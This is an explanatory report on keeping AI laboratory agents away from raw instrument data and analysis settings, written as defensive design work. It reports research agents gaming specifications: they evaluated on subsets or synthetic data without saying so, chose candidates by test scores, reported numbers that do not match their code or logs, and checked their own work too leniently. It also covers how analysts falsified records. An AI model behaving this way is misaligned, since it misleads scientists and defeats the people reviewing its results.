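# Separating AI laboratory agents from raw instrument data: least-privilege and tamper-evident designs

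## How a laboratory measurement becomes a reported result

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. In a growing number of these laboratories, the software that chooses is an AI agent, a language-model system that plans steps and carries them out by calling software tools. The agent may also analyse the measurements and draft the conclusions, so it can influence how the laboratory records and processes the measurements meant to judge its own work. Separating the agent from the raw instrument data means arranging permissions, storage and software so that the agent can request and read measurements but cannot change the record or the calculation that turns the record into a score.

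*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts of a self-driving laboratory: automated instruments, AI, and orchestration software that coordinates the other two. This software also collects and manages the data, so it can both pass an agent's commands to the instruments and hold their results.

### How much agents run in 2026

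*AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. Its agents search the literature, choose reagents, put together the procedure, write the code for the machines, operate more than 20 kinds of equipment and analyse the results. In one demonstration, AutoDNA wrote digital data into DNA, stored it, sequenced it and decoded it, using 11,382 equipment operations. The researchers say the data came back without error. People still refill reagents and service the machines, and 中村 notes that the demonstration covers particular experiments on prepared equipment, not research in general.

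*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, preprint) describes a laboratory in which one agent plans the experiment and another, the "Hardware Executor & Validator Agent", runs the code on the machines, validates the results and sends them back to the planner. The cycle repeats until the results meet preset objectives. In a DNA synthesis task, the user prioritised yield over speed. Over successive rounds the agents changed a washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised reagent concentrations, and the average yield per step rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. A gel analysis of the optimised procedure gave 97.7%, suggesting the final yield is real. However, the same agent runs the experiment and validates the results, and its output helps decide when the work counts as finished.

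### From sample to claim

Suppose a chemist tells an agent to maximise the yield of a reaction on a plate, a tray of small wells that each hold a slightly different version of the reaction. The laboratory measures the wells by LC–MS (liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry), which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Each well also receives an internal standard, a known amount of a reference compound. Yield is proportional to the ratio of the product's signal to the standard's. If the instrument injects a little less liquid than it should, that ratio stays about the same because both signals shrink.

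The agent rightly has a great deal of influence at the sample stage, because the chemist wants it to pick reagents, temperatures and times. It may also choose which wells to measure and how often. Mistakes in preparing the sample also occur at this stage, before any file exists.

The liquid then passes through a column, which the compounds leave at different times, and the mass spectrometer turns them into ions and produces an electrical signal. An agent that controls the acquisition settings, such as the range of masses the instrument measures, affects what the signal can contain. The instrument's computer writes the signal to a file in a folder. If the agent's account can write to that folder, the agent could replace or delete the file, either deliberately or because of a bug in its code.

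Next comes processing. On a plot of signal against time, each compound appears as a peak on top of some background. Software decides where the peak starts and stops, draws a baseline under it, and adds up what lies between. The formula in *HappyTools*, an open description of one such program, is a plain sum over the *n* data points of the peak:

*A* = Σ *t*ₘ *I*ᵢ

where *I*ᵢ is the intensity at each point and *t*ₘ is the time the instrument takes to measure a point. Subtracting the baseline removes the background's share.

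In one well, for example, the product peak might have an area of 480 and the internal standard's peak 1,000, which gives a ratio of 0.48. If the software drew a lower baseline under the product peak, it would count some background as product. An increase in the area to 540 would raise the ratio to 0.54, and the apparent yield would rise by an eighth with no change in the chemistry. Trimming the standard's peak area to about 889 while leaving the product's at 480 would have the same effect.

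A score is calculated from many such ratios. Someone has to decide whether to use the best well or the average of several repeats, and which wells to exclude as failed. An agent that makes those decisions after seeing the ratios has another chance to raise the score. The last step is to write a sentence such as "the new conditions improved yield by 12.5%", and an agent that writes it also chooses which runs to mention.

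### Raw data, derived data and metadata

Raw data are the first durable record of an instrument's signal, together with the metadata needed to interpret it. Derived data are anything computed from raw data, such as the area of 480, the ratio of 0.48 or a ranking of the wells. This definition of raw data follows the one that the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses for the industries it inspects. MHRA's *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) describes raw data as the "first-capture of information" and requires that they permit full reconstruction of the activities. It does not accept a paper copy of an electronic file that an analyst can reprocess, so a printed chromatogram with the peaks already integrated does not qualify. For a simple balance or pH meter that stores nothing, the printout is the raw data. Usage varies, and MHRA's *Updated data integrity requirements for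 GLP monitoring programme members* (2021) notes that OECD guidance defines "derived data" as a separate term and words its definitions of "raw data" and "metadata" differently.

Metadata are data that give other data their context. The MHRA guidance gives the example of the number 3.5, which is meaningless without the information that it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, weighed by J Smith on 1 July 2014. A less obvious example is the Orbitrap, a widely used type of mass analyser that stores intensity as ions per second. *Selected Ion Monitoring for Orbitrap-Based Metabolomics* shows that a stored intensity of one million can mean 100,000 ions collected over 100 milliseconds or 1,000 ions over one millisecond, and that the second measurement is much noisier. If a laboratory protects the intensities but loses the collection times, it has protected only part of its raw data.

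The phrase "first durable record" is also hard to apply to the Orbitrap, because the instrument processes the signal heavily before it saves anything. Trapped ions oscillate along a central electrode and induce a tiny current on the outer electrodes. The instrument averages several short recordings of this current, called microscans, and then applies a Fourier transform to obtain a mass spectrum, as *Improving the Sensitivity of Fourier Transform Mass Spectrometer (Orbitrap) for Online Measurements* explains. Keenan, Trindade and colleagues (2025), in *Orbitrap noise structure and method for noise unbiased multivariate analysis*, report that it then sets values below a noise threshold to zero to reduce the volume of data, which discards most of the spectrum. Their spectra of a silver sample had about 2.5 million points each, the vast majority pure noise, and only points above the threshold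 reached the RAW file. Even among the silver peaks selected for study, about 43.8% of the readings at the lowest beam current were zeros.

The file that the manufacturer calls RAW has already been processed. If a weak product peak falls below the threshold, protecting the file afterward can't recover it. A laboratory can move the first durable record closer to the detector, but this requires extra hardware and produces larger files. *External Data Systems Enable Enhanced (and Sustainable) Fourier Transform Mass Spectrometry Imaging* (2024) describes a second recorder, placed between an Orbitrap's preamplifier and its built-in data system, that saved the earlier signal alongside the usual reduced file. Most laboratories will probably settle for the RAW file. Those that do should say so and record the settings that produced it.

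### Access and tampering

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. The agent in the LC–MS example needs to propose reaction conditions and read ratios, but not to edit files in the instrument's folder.

At a trust boundary, a component's requests are checked by something the component cannot change. AutoDNA's agents reach the machines through a layer of simple commands, such as one that sets a thermal cycler's temperature. This layer is not a trust boundary, because, according to Wu and colleagues, an agent writes it from the instruments' documentation. It makes the machines easier for the agents to use but does not by itself restrict what they can do.

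A tamper-resistant system makes data hard to change, while a tamper-evident system lets people detect a change afterwards but may not prevent it. Under the MHRA guidance, access rights should prevent unauthorised amendments, and where prevention is impossible, an audit trail (a time-stamped record of who or what changed the data) should capture them. The guidance also warns that integrity controls do not guarantee quality, so a perfectly preserved file can still hold a bad measurement.

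### The argument for separation

The case for separating agents from raw data rests on four premises:

1. People judge the agent by a derived number.
2. The agent can move that number without improving the experiment.
3. Optimisation or ordinary error will sometimes do exactly that.
4. A reader of the final report often cannot tell.

If all four hold, some reported improvements will be artefacts that nobody catches, and it makes sense to put the record and the calculation out of the agent's reach.

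Derived scores are common. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for better formulations the usual entry point for self-driving laboratories. In that search, each trial returns one number or a few, sometimes only a "proxy score". OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 choose reaction mixtures for making protein, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) reports a 40% cut in cost per gram. That figure depends on how much protein was measured, and a reading 10% too high would lower the apparent cost by about 9%. Arguably, many laboratories do not work this way. Chen and colleagues stress that soft-matter experiments tend to produce curves, images and time series, and a chemist who looks at a whole curve has more to go on than a ratio, so derived scores matter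 less where people look at the data. In a closed loop, though, some rule has to turn the curve into a decision, and the output of that rule is also a derived number.

How much processing alone can change a result depends on the peaks. *Machine Learning for Absolute Quantification of Unidentified Compounds in Non-Targeted LC/HRMS* (2022) compares concentration estimates from the same LC–MS data integrated by hand and by a program. For the test compounds, the estimates were off by a mean factor of 10.2 with manual integration and 35.1 with the program. *Estimating LoD-s Based on the Ionization Efficiency Values* (2024) describes a similar comparison on standard solutions, where 104 compounds passed a linearity check after manual integration and only 33 after automatic integration. Both studies compare a person with a program, so they show how much results can vary with processing, but not how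 much an agent could gain by adjusting one setting.

A good peak leaves little room to change the result through integration. *Improvement of Peak Integration in Capillary Electrophoresis* (2026), on a related separation technique, cites work on liquid chromatography in which integration error matters less than sample preparation once the signal exceeds the noise a hundredfold. A jump from 480 to 540 is believable for a small peak on a sloping background and hard to believe for a tall, isolated one. This narrows the premise to weak and overlapping peaks, where the right answer is also least clear. Even experts in the capillary electrophoresis work integrated the same peaks differently. Moving a baseline is sometimes right, since manual integration becomes necessary when fixed automatic settings integrate a peak badly, according to *Peak Integration of Electropherograms in GMP and Research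 Labs* (2025).

Such shifts can be expected even without bad intent. If all 96 wells on a plate have the same true ratio, 0.48, and measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the 96 readings will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, at roughly 0.53. An agent that follows instructions to report its best well will therefore report an improvement that does not exist. The same selection favours any processing change that happens to raise the ratios, because a search that keeps whatever scores higher cannot distinguish better chemistry from a more favourable choice of baseline.

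Evidence from physical laboratories is thin. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) recounts that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory at Berkeley, reported dozens of new materials in *Nature* in 2023, and that a correction followed after outside researchers raised questions. This is evidence of ordinary error, not of an agent trying to raise its own score, though people and AI agents have altered results they controlled in other settings. But the premise is only that such problems sometimes occur, and these laboratories run many experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the OpenAI–Ginkgo project tested more than 36,000 reaction compositions. A processing fault in one test per thousand would affect about 36 of them.

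In a written report, a ratio of 0.54 from a generous baseline looks identical to one from a better catalyst. Laboratories can publish their data to help readers check such results. AutoDNA's sequencing data and agent outputs are public, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), and outsiders did catch the problems at the A-Lab. Open data help a great deal, but only if the published files are the original ones and none are missing, which a reader cannot establish from the files alone. According to the MHRA guidance, someone using a simple stand-alone instrument may likewise repeat a test until it gives the desired outcome, with little chance of detection.

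### Five designs

Five designs act on different stages between sample and claim. The first three concern the record, and the other two the calculation that produced 0.48.

- Restricted permissions let the agent request approved measurements and read the results, without access to the files or settings behind them.
- A write-once store accepts each new raw file and refuses to overwrite or delete it for a set period.
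- Hashing at the instrument attaches a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, as soon as the file exists.
- Version-locked analysis software computes every peak area with code and configuration that the laboratory has fixed and that the agent can run but not edit.
- Processing parameters fixed in advance commit the laboratory to its baseline and exclusion rules before anyone, human or agent, has seen the data.

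## How people and AI agents have altered results they controlled

The case for separation assumes that whoever controls a result will sometimes change it, on purpose or by mistake. For people, the best evidence comes from laboratories that test medicines, because government inspectors examine the laboratories' computers and publish their findings. For AI agents, it comes from a few studies since 2025, all about research done in software.

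### Analysts in drug-testing laboratories

Drug manufacturers test every batch before release, and a failing result means an investigation and a delay. The analyst who first sees that result is often the person who runs the instrument, processes the data and writes up the test. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds serious violations, it sends the firm a warning letter and publishes it. Many of these letters concern high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which is the separation step of LC–MS but is usually used with a simpler detector than a mass spectrometer. The analyst injects a small amount of the sample and gets a plot of peaks called a chromatogram.

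Laboratories sometimes leave injections out of their reports. Shimoga Chemicals, a maker of drug ingredients, acknowledged undocumented trial injections (unofficial runs), unreported data, discarded printouts and inadequate review of its electronic records, according to an FDA letter to the firm dated 13 July 2026 (FDA, 2026). Nobody in its quality unit had reviewed the electronic data for one batch that the firm shipped to the US market.

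Trial runs can be innocent, since an analyst may want to check that the instrument has stabilized. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, FDA accepts such checks but expects laboratories to run them on a separate reference material. An analyst who injects the actual sample sees the result before deciding whether the test counts.

An FDA letter to Ava Inc. dated 14 April 2026 (FDA, 2026) also mentions chromatograms that an analyst said were trial injections. The audit trail of an infrared spectrometer at the same laboratory showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, although the daily usage log recorded drug tests on it that week. The analyst said the system often crashed, which may be true, but the audit trail cannot be used to confirm that week's tests.

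Some analysts routinely deleted runs. In an older FDA letter excerpted by Ofni Systems, a compliance-software company, an analyst told the inspector that the laboratory's practice was to make more injections than the procedure required and then delete any undesirable result. The aim was to pass "system suitability", a check that the instrument gives consistent readings before analysts use it to test samples.

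Suppose the procedure requires five injections of a standard, with a relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of at most 2%. Peak areas of 1,000, 1,006, 994, 1,002 and 1,050 give 2.2%, which fails. If the analyst makes a sixth injection, gets 998 and deletes the 1,050, the remaining five give about 0.4%, which passes even though the instrument is no steadier than before.

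Samples can also be re-tested until they pass. In another letter that Ofni Systems reprints, FDA investigators describe a firm that routinely re-tested HPLC samples and deleted the earlier chromatograms without justification. Management acknowledged that staff could delete and repeat injections when they disliked the results. FDA calls this "testing into compliance". A batch with a one-in-six chance of passing any single test has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five tests.

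The laboratory's own software let analysts do these things. One firm gave every analyst system-administrator privileges, which let them modify, overwrite and delete original raw files, according to Ofni Systems. At another, analysts saved injections in a folder named "Test" that had no audit trail. Inspectors found that files had disappeared from the folder, and the firm could not establish what the injections were, who had made them or when they were deleted, according to a letter reprinted by Ofni Systems. In a third case, described in Ofni Systems' *Data Integrity*, analysts admitted setting back the clock on their HPLC systems and repeating analyses, and the first results were gone.

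Adamson Analytical Laboratories ran HPLC and gas chromatography instruments without activated audit trails from April 2018 to February 2021, and its laboratory staff had administrator privileges on the gas chromatography systems, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER*, a summary of the case. Staff could therefore have altered data without leaving a trace, but these violations don't show that they did. Adamson's worksheets also contained unvalidated formulas that produced erroneous data, apparently by mistake.

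FDA's *WARNING LETTER* to another firm describes a similarly ambiguous case, in which investigators found about 36 deleted files or folders in a computer's recycle bin. The firm replied that these were working copies and that the originals were still in the database. FDA rejected the reply because the firm had not gone back to assess the effect on its data. If the originals had been in a store that nobody at the firm could alter, the firm could have produced them to show that the deleted files were copies.

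Some analysts leave every file in place but redraw the baseline under a peak until the area suits them, as in the step from 480 to 540 on the reaction plate. Inspectors can't simply forbid manual integration because it is sometimes necessary. Under the MHRA guidance, laboratories should keep repeated processing visible when someone has progressively modified the parameters. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the area rose slightly with each of four attempts, which the fourth attempt alone would not show.

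FDA's published letters show that trained people have altered results by ordinary means when they controlled both the instrument and its records. The letters can't be used to estimate how often analysts do this, because they cover only firms that failed inspection.

### The rules for electronic laboratory records

Regulators want records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). A reader should be able to tell who made the record, read it, trust that its author made it at the time of the work, and find the first version or a true copy. Setting back a clock violates the requirement that records be contemporaneous, and deleting the first chromatogram violates the requirement that they be original.

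Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997, is the main US rule on electronic records. It sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Firms must limit system access to authorised people and keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, and each electronic signature must belong to one individual.

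Part 211, the set of manufacturing rules that the FDA cites in its letters to Ava and Adamson, also requires laboratory records to include complete data from all tests. Trial injections and deleted runs break this rule even if every reported number is correct. Adamson also offered to review only a subset of its audit trails in future. The FDA (2021) called this inadequate because the rules require the firm to review the data, including audit trails, before it releases a batch.

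Part 11, which requires audit trails, was more than twenty years old when Adamson's were off, and the finding about its computer controls repeated one from a 2016 warning letter. Laboratory staff who hold the administrator password can turn audit trails off despite the rule. The five designs try to build the same requirements into the equipment, so that neither an analyst nor an agent can waive them.

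AI agents also make it harder to attribute actions. If an agent works through a scientist's login, the audit trail records everything the agent does, including any mistakes, under the scientist's name. As with shared accounts, the obvious remedy is to give each agent a separate identity with its own limited rights.

Annex 11 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice covers computerised systems, and its current version took effect in 2011. Regulators have drafted a much longer replacement, along with a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, and consulted on both from July to October 2025. Clinical Pathways expected a final Annex 11 by mid-2026 (*EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11*, 2025). IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that neither draft had been adopted by August 2026, so the 2011 version of Annex 11 still applied and Annex 22 was not binding.

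The draft Annex 22, as published by PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, covers only "static" AI models, which don't adapt during use, in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft also ruled out generative AI and large language models for critical applications. Under the draft, an agent could not decide which peaks count toward a batch's release.

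However, regulators may drop the exclusion. According to GMP Publishing, many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on language models and preferred rules that depend on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on the question for 30 June and 1 July 2026. If regulators drop the ban, they will have to decide what an agent may access in a drug laboratory. Either way, these annexes govern the manufacture of medicines, and a university laboratory with a robot and an agent has no equivalent rule to follow.

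### Tests of two automated research systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether software agents behave similarly. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task to make sure it had not appeared in the systems' training data. The system has to build a program that predicts whether a hidden rule will accept or reject a sequence of coloured shapes.

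Machine-learning researchers develop such a program on training and validation data and keep a separate test set for one final measurement. The test score corresponds to yield in the chemistry example. A researcher who checks it during development can end up with a program that works well only on that test set.

Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to find out whether the systems had looked at the test data. A program that has learned the rule perfectly then scores only 80% or 70%, so a higher score means something has gone wrong. Agent Laboratory exceeded this limit in one of 20 runs, by one percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20 and scored 100% in three of those.

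In the suspicious runs, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 had changed the data rather than peeking. They had evaluated their programs on a subset of the dataset or on a new dataset they had generated. Agent Laboratory did this in two runs and disclosed neither change in its papers. In one of those runs, it logged that a synthetic dataset would allow faster prototyping. The AI Scientist v2 disclosed its changes in some papers but not in others. The equivalent in a chemistry lab would be an agent calculating the yield from a convenient third of the wells, or from a simulated plate, and reporting it as the real yield.

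Shortcuts to save time explain this better than an attempt to cheat, since the second Agent Laboratory run scored below the ceiling. But the resulting scores were still wrong, including three perfect scores on a task with a ceiling of 70% or 80%.

Selection among finished experiments was a more systematic problem. Both systems run several candidate experiments and use a reward function to score them and choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a second version in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A reward function that does not use test results should choose the same candidates in both versions.

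| Candidate chosen (200 trials per condition) | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When The AI Scientist v2 was given reversed scores, it picked the worst candidate about half the time. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the measured target without achieving what the target was meant to measure. It can happen without intent, and in this case the reward function had access to the test scores and favoured high ones. A developer could remove much of the bias, whether or not it was intentional, by withholding those scores until the system has committed to a candidate.

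The evidence that AI systems choose flattering metrics is weaker. Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid accuracy measures and added noise that lowered one more than the other. If the systems were picking favourable numbers, they should have dropped the lower measure. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. With one measure listed first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure looked worse. With the other listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the more favourable one in the other three, which are too few to support a conclusion. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both requested measures with others, such as training loss, in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition.

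Results on dataset choice were also mixed. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly among difficulty levels, but when the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices in the easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, a report on a conference talk by Shah, describes the systems as having "engaged in misconduct". This claim is stronger than the paper's, since Luo and colleagues write that they found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse. They tested only two systems, with 2025 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in use now. The reward-function result should stay relevant for longer because it comes from what the component could access.

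Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect the four faults, using 200 examples for each, half with the fault and half without. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74.0%, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean examples. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, and naturally occurring ones may be harder or easier to detect. Still, the results are good evidence that a finished report often doesn't show how its author arrived at the number. An auditor would lose most of the benefit of the logs and code if the agent could edit its own logs.

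### What failed in 114 of 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine agents using current models. Each agent had to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists from US Department of Energy national laboratories proposed the direction for each follow-up and listed the conditions a good one had to meet. The agents received the original paper, code and data, had no time limit, and could return to their work up to five times.

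Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 (84%) failed the integrity check. Each problem had a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a reader could trust the work, such as whether every number in the paper traced back to a log. The agents saw these conditions before they began. Under the main grading, one failed question failed the paper, so the definition of failure was much broader than inventing results.

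Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories:

- The paper did not match the code, in 90 papers.
- Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, in 85.
- The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed, in 68.
- The agent used held-out data during development, in 23.
- Comparisons or conclusions were misleading, in 21.
- The paper misreported baseline results, the older scores that a new method has to beat, in 15.
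- The agent typed in results and presented them as computed, in 2.

GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. Even Astra, the best of the nine, failed on 4 papers, and it used held-out data during development for one of its 15. Separation therefore still seems necessary for these agents, though better models might make it unnecessary.

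Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs were missing. There is no sign of bad faith, and the error survived later reviews because the agent trusted its own checker. Lee and colleagues examined 64 runs by hand and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58 of them. Comparing the completed runs with a list of planned runs that the agent could not change would have exposed the gap immediately.

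### Wrong numbers from real files

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 135 papers to find out how much was invented. The integrity check involved 2,376 questions across all the papers, and the agents failed 469 of them, about 20%. The failure rate for papers was higher, at 84%, because a paper failed if it failed any of its 17 or 18 questions. The agents failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code, 5% of those about selective reporting, and 1% of those about typed-in values.

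A manual check of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers found 53 claims that the right source did not support. In 47 of these, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the score of the unmodified method it was supposed to improve on. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of one run as the mean of three. The other 6 numbers had no identifiable source, though some may have come from earlier literature or from calculations that the agent never saved. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, real numbers in the wrong place made up 81% of the unsupported claims.

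This looks more like sloppy bookkeeping than fraud. But the labels record only where a number came from, not whether the mistake improved the agent's result, so they can't rule out that errors favoured the agent. A check that only searched the output files for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Preserving the raw data perfectly would therefore have helped little unless each reported number was also linked to the run that produced it.

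The figure of 114 also depends on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was the model used in the highest-scoring agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5 in a different setup, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the count. Lee and colleagues' grading matched the original scientists' opinions on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its goal, but this comparison did not test whether the papers were honest.

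### Selection, error and the missing laboratory evidence

The clearest case of recent agents apparently selecting results on purpose comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection was removed. The drug analysts did something very similar with extra injections, and a laboratory could limit the practice in the same way, by keeping every run and deciding in advance how many count.

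AI agents with control over their results do not always inflate them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code and raw model outputs behind two agent-written papers. They found no significant "reward hacking", which they defined narrowly as deceiving the verifier into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, though two papers are a small sample.

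*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which 80% of agent-generated results were "fabricated or invalid", and notes that the earlier benchmark was not designed to study integrity. "Invalid" covers everything from a lie to a bug, which can make the figure hard to use. The distinction matters less for laboratory design than for assigning blame, because storage that blocks deletions stops a careless script and a dishonest analyst equally well. It matters more when results are calculated from the data, because an honest agent that makes bookkeeping errors needs better links between numbers and files, while one that searches for a flattering result needs its choices fixed before it sees any results.

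None of these studies documents an agent altering the record of a physical instrument, because every task ran in code. Some alterations are easier in software research than in a laboratory. An agent can generate a fake dataset in seconds and easily repeat a training run a hundred times, while each real plate uses up reagents and instrument time. However, a reviewer can rerun code but often can't rerun a sample. The rates from *Into the Unknown* therefore should not be applied to self-driving laboratories. But an agent with write access to the instrument's folder and control of the peak-integration software has the same opportunity to alter results as the drug analysts had, and most of the alterations in the following table require only that access and control.

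| Alteration | Who made it | Design meant to stop or expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting an unwelcome run | Drug analysts | Write-once store |
| Running a sample unofficially and leaving it out of the report | Drug analysts | Restricted permissions, so that every run needs a logged request; write-once store, which keeps the file |
| Repeating a test until it passes, or reporting the best of many runs | Drug analysts; agents in InnovationEval | Parameters fixed in advance, including the number of repeats; write-once store |
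| Redrawing baselines until the peak area suits | A concern of the MHRA guidance on drug analysts | Version-locked software; parameters fixed in advance |
| Switching off the audit trail or setting back the clock | Drug analysts | Restricted permissions |
| Replacing the supplied data with a subset or a synthetic set | Agent Laboratory; The AI Scientist v2 | Hashing at the instrument, with analysis software that accepts only matching files; exclusion rules fixed in advance |
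| Choosing a candidate by its test score | Agent Laboratory; The AI Scientist v2 | Restricted permissions, which withhold the score; selection rule fixed in advance |
| Substituting a different metric | The AI Scientist v2 | Version-locked software |
| Attaching a real number to the wrong run | Agents writing follow-up papers | Version-locked software that stores each result with the hash of its source file |
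| Claiming work that never took place | Agents writing follow-up papers | Write-once store, in which the missing run has no file; no design checks the wording of the paper |

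## Restricting what an agent may read, run and change

Drug-testing analysts could delete chromatograms and set back clocks because their accounts had rights they did not need to test samples. The remedy is least privilege, the principle that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists it as one of eight principles for controlling who can use or modify stored information.

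Their main reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, according to the page that *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints for a computer security course. That reason also applies to AI agents, whose mistakes in the 135 follow-up papers looked more like bad bookkeeping than fraud. Least privilege also makes problems easier to investigate. If a file goes missing from a raw-data folder that only the instrument's software can write to, there is one program to examine.

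Three of their other principles matter in a laboratory:

- Fail-safe defaults: the system should list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If someone forgets to list a new instrument, the agent gets a refusal and somebody soon notices. With a list of prohibitions, the same oversight gives the agent access, and nobody may notice for months.
- Complete mediation: the system should check every request, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If a scientist approves a series of runs in the morning and withdraws approval at noon, the afternoon's runs should fail.
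- Separation of privilege: where feasible, an action should need two keys held by different people or programs, so that one mistake is not enough.

### Levels of authority

"Access to the instrument" can mean very different things. For the LC–MS example, it helps to distinguish five levels of authority:

1. Reading data, such as opening the file from a finished run or checking the queue.
2. Proposing an action, such as drafting a request to inject well C3, which a person then approves or rejects.
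3. Running an approved method, which is a named set of instrument settings that someone has reviewed and that the agent may run but not edit.
4. Editing settings, such as the injection volume, the detector gain or the calibration.
5. Administering the system, which includes creating accounts, changing the list of approved methods and switching the audit trail on or off.

An agent that chooses reaction conditions needs at most the first three levels. AutoPILOT, an assistant under development for X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory, has only the first two. It can look up devices and draft commands, but a user reviews each command before it runs. An agent with the fifth level effectively has all the others, because it can grant them to itself.

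Read access alone can be harmful. The AI Scientist v2 favoured candidates with high test scores because its reward function had access to those scores. A laboratory might therefore let an agent read the data from most wells on a plate but withhold a few validation wells until the agent has committed to a set of conditions.

An agent that can only run approved methods could still repeat a well until it gives a high reading, without changing any settings. Permission to run methods therefore usually needs a limit on the number of runs.

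### How settings change the raw data

Instrument settings should have their own permission level because they affect the data before any file exists. Write-once storage and hashing protect a file only once it is saved, so they cannot show that the instrument was set up badly.

The well with a product peak area of 480 and an internal standard area of 1,000 has a ratio of 0.48. An agent might reasonably double the injection volume to make weak peaks easier to see. Both areas should then double, to 960 and 2,000, leaving the ratio unchanged. But detectors often respond less than proportionally to very strong signals. If the product peak reaches 960 but the standard's reaches only 1,778, the ratio is 0.54, and the yield appears to have risen by an eighth.

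Changing the gain, the amount by which a detector amplifies its signal, can have the same effect. If the instrument records the product and the standard on separate channels, raising the gain by 12.5% on the product's channel alone also turns 0.48 into 0.54.

Poor calibration can make even the simplest raw data wrong. A balance that reads 2% high prints 102 mg for a 100 mg sample, and that printout is the raw record.

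In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto let an agent run measurements on an LC–MS instrument. Their samples contained about 86% acetonitrile, a solvent, but the method began with only 5% acetonitrile flowing through the column. The mismatch distorted the peaks of compounds that left the column early, including the starting material, whose ultraviolet (UV) peak areas could not be measured reliably.

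Approved methods keep such settings fixed. Under the Toronto agent's instructions, the method stays locked during a series of runs because peak areas and retention times (how long each compound takes to leave the column) are comparable only within one method. The instructions also cap the injection volume. However, the mismatched solvent was part of the locked method, so locking made the runs comparable but did not correct the mismatch.

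### Places to enforce a rule
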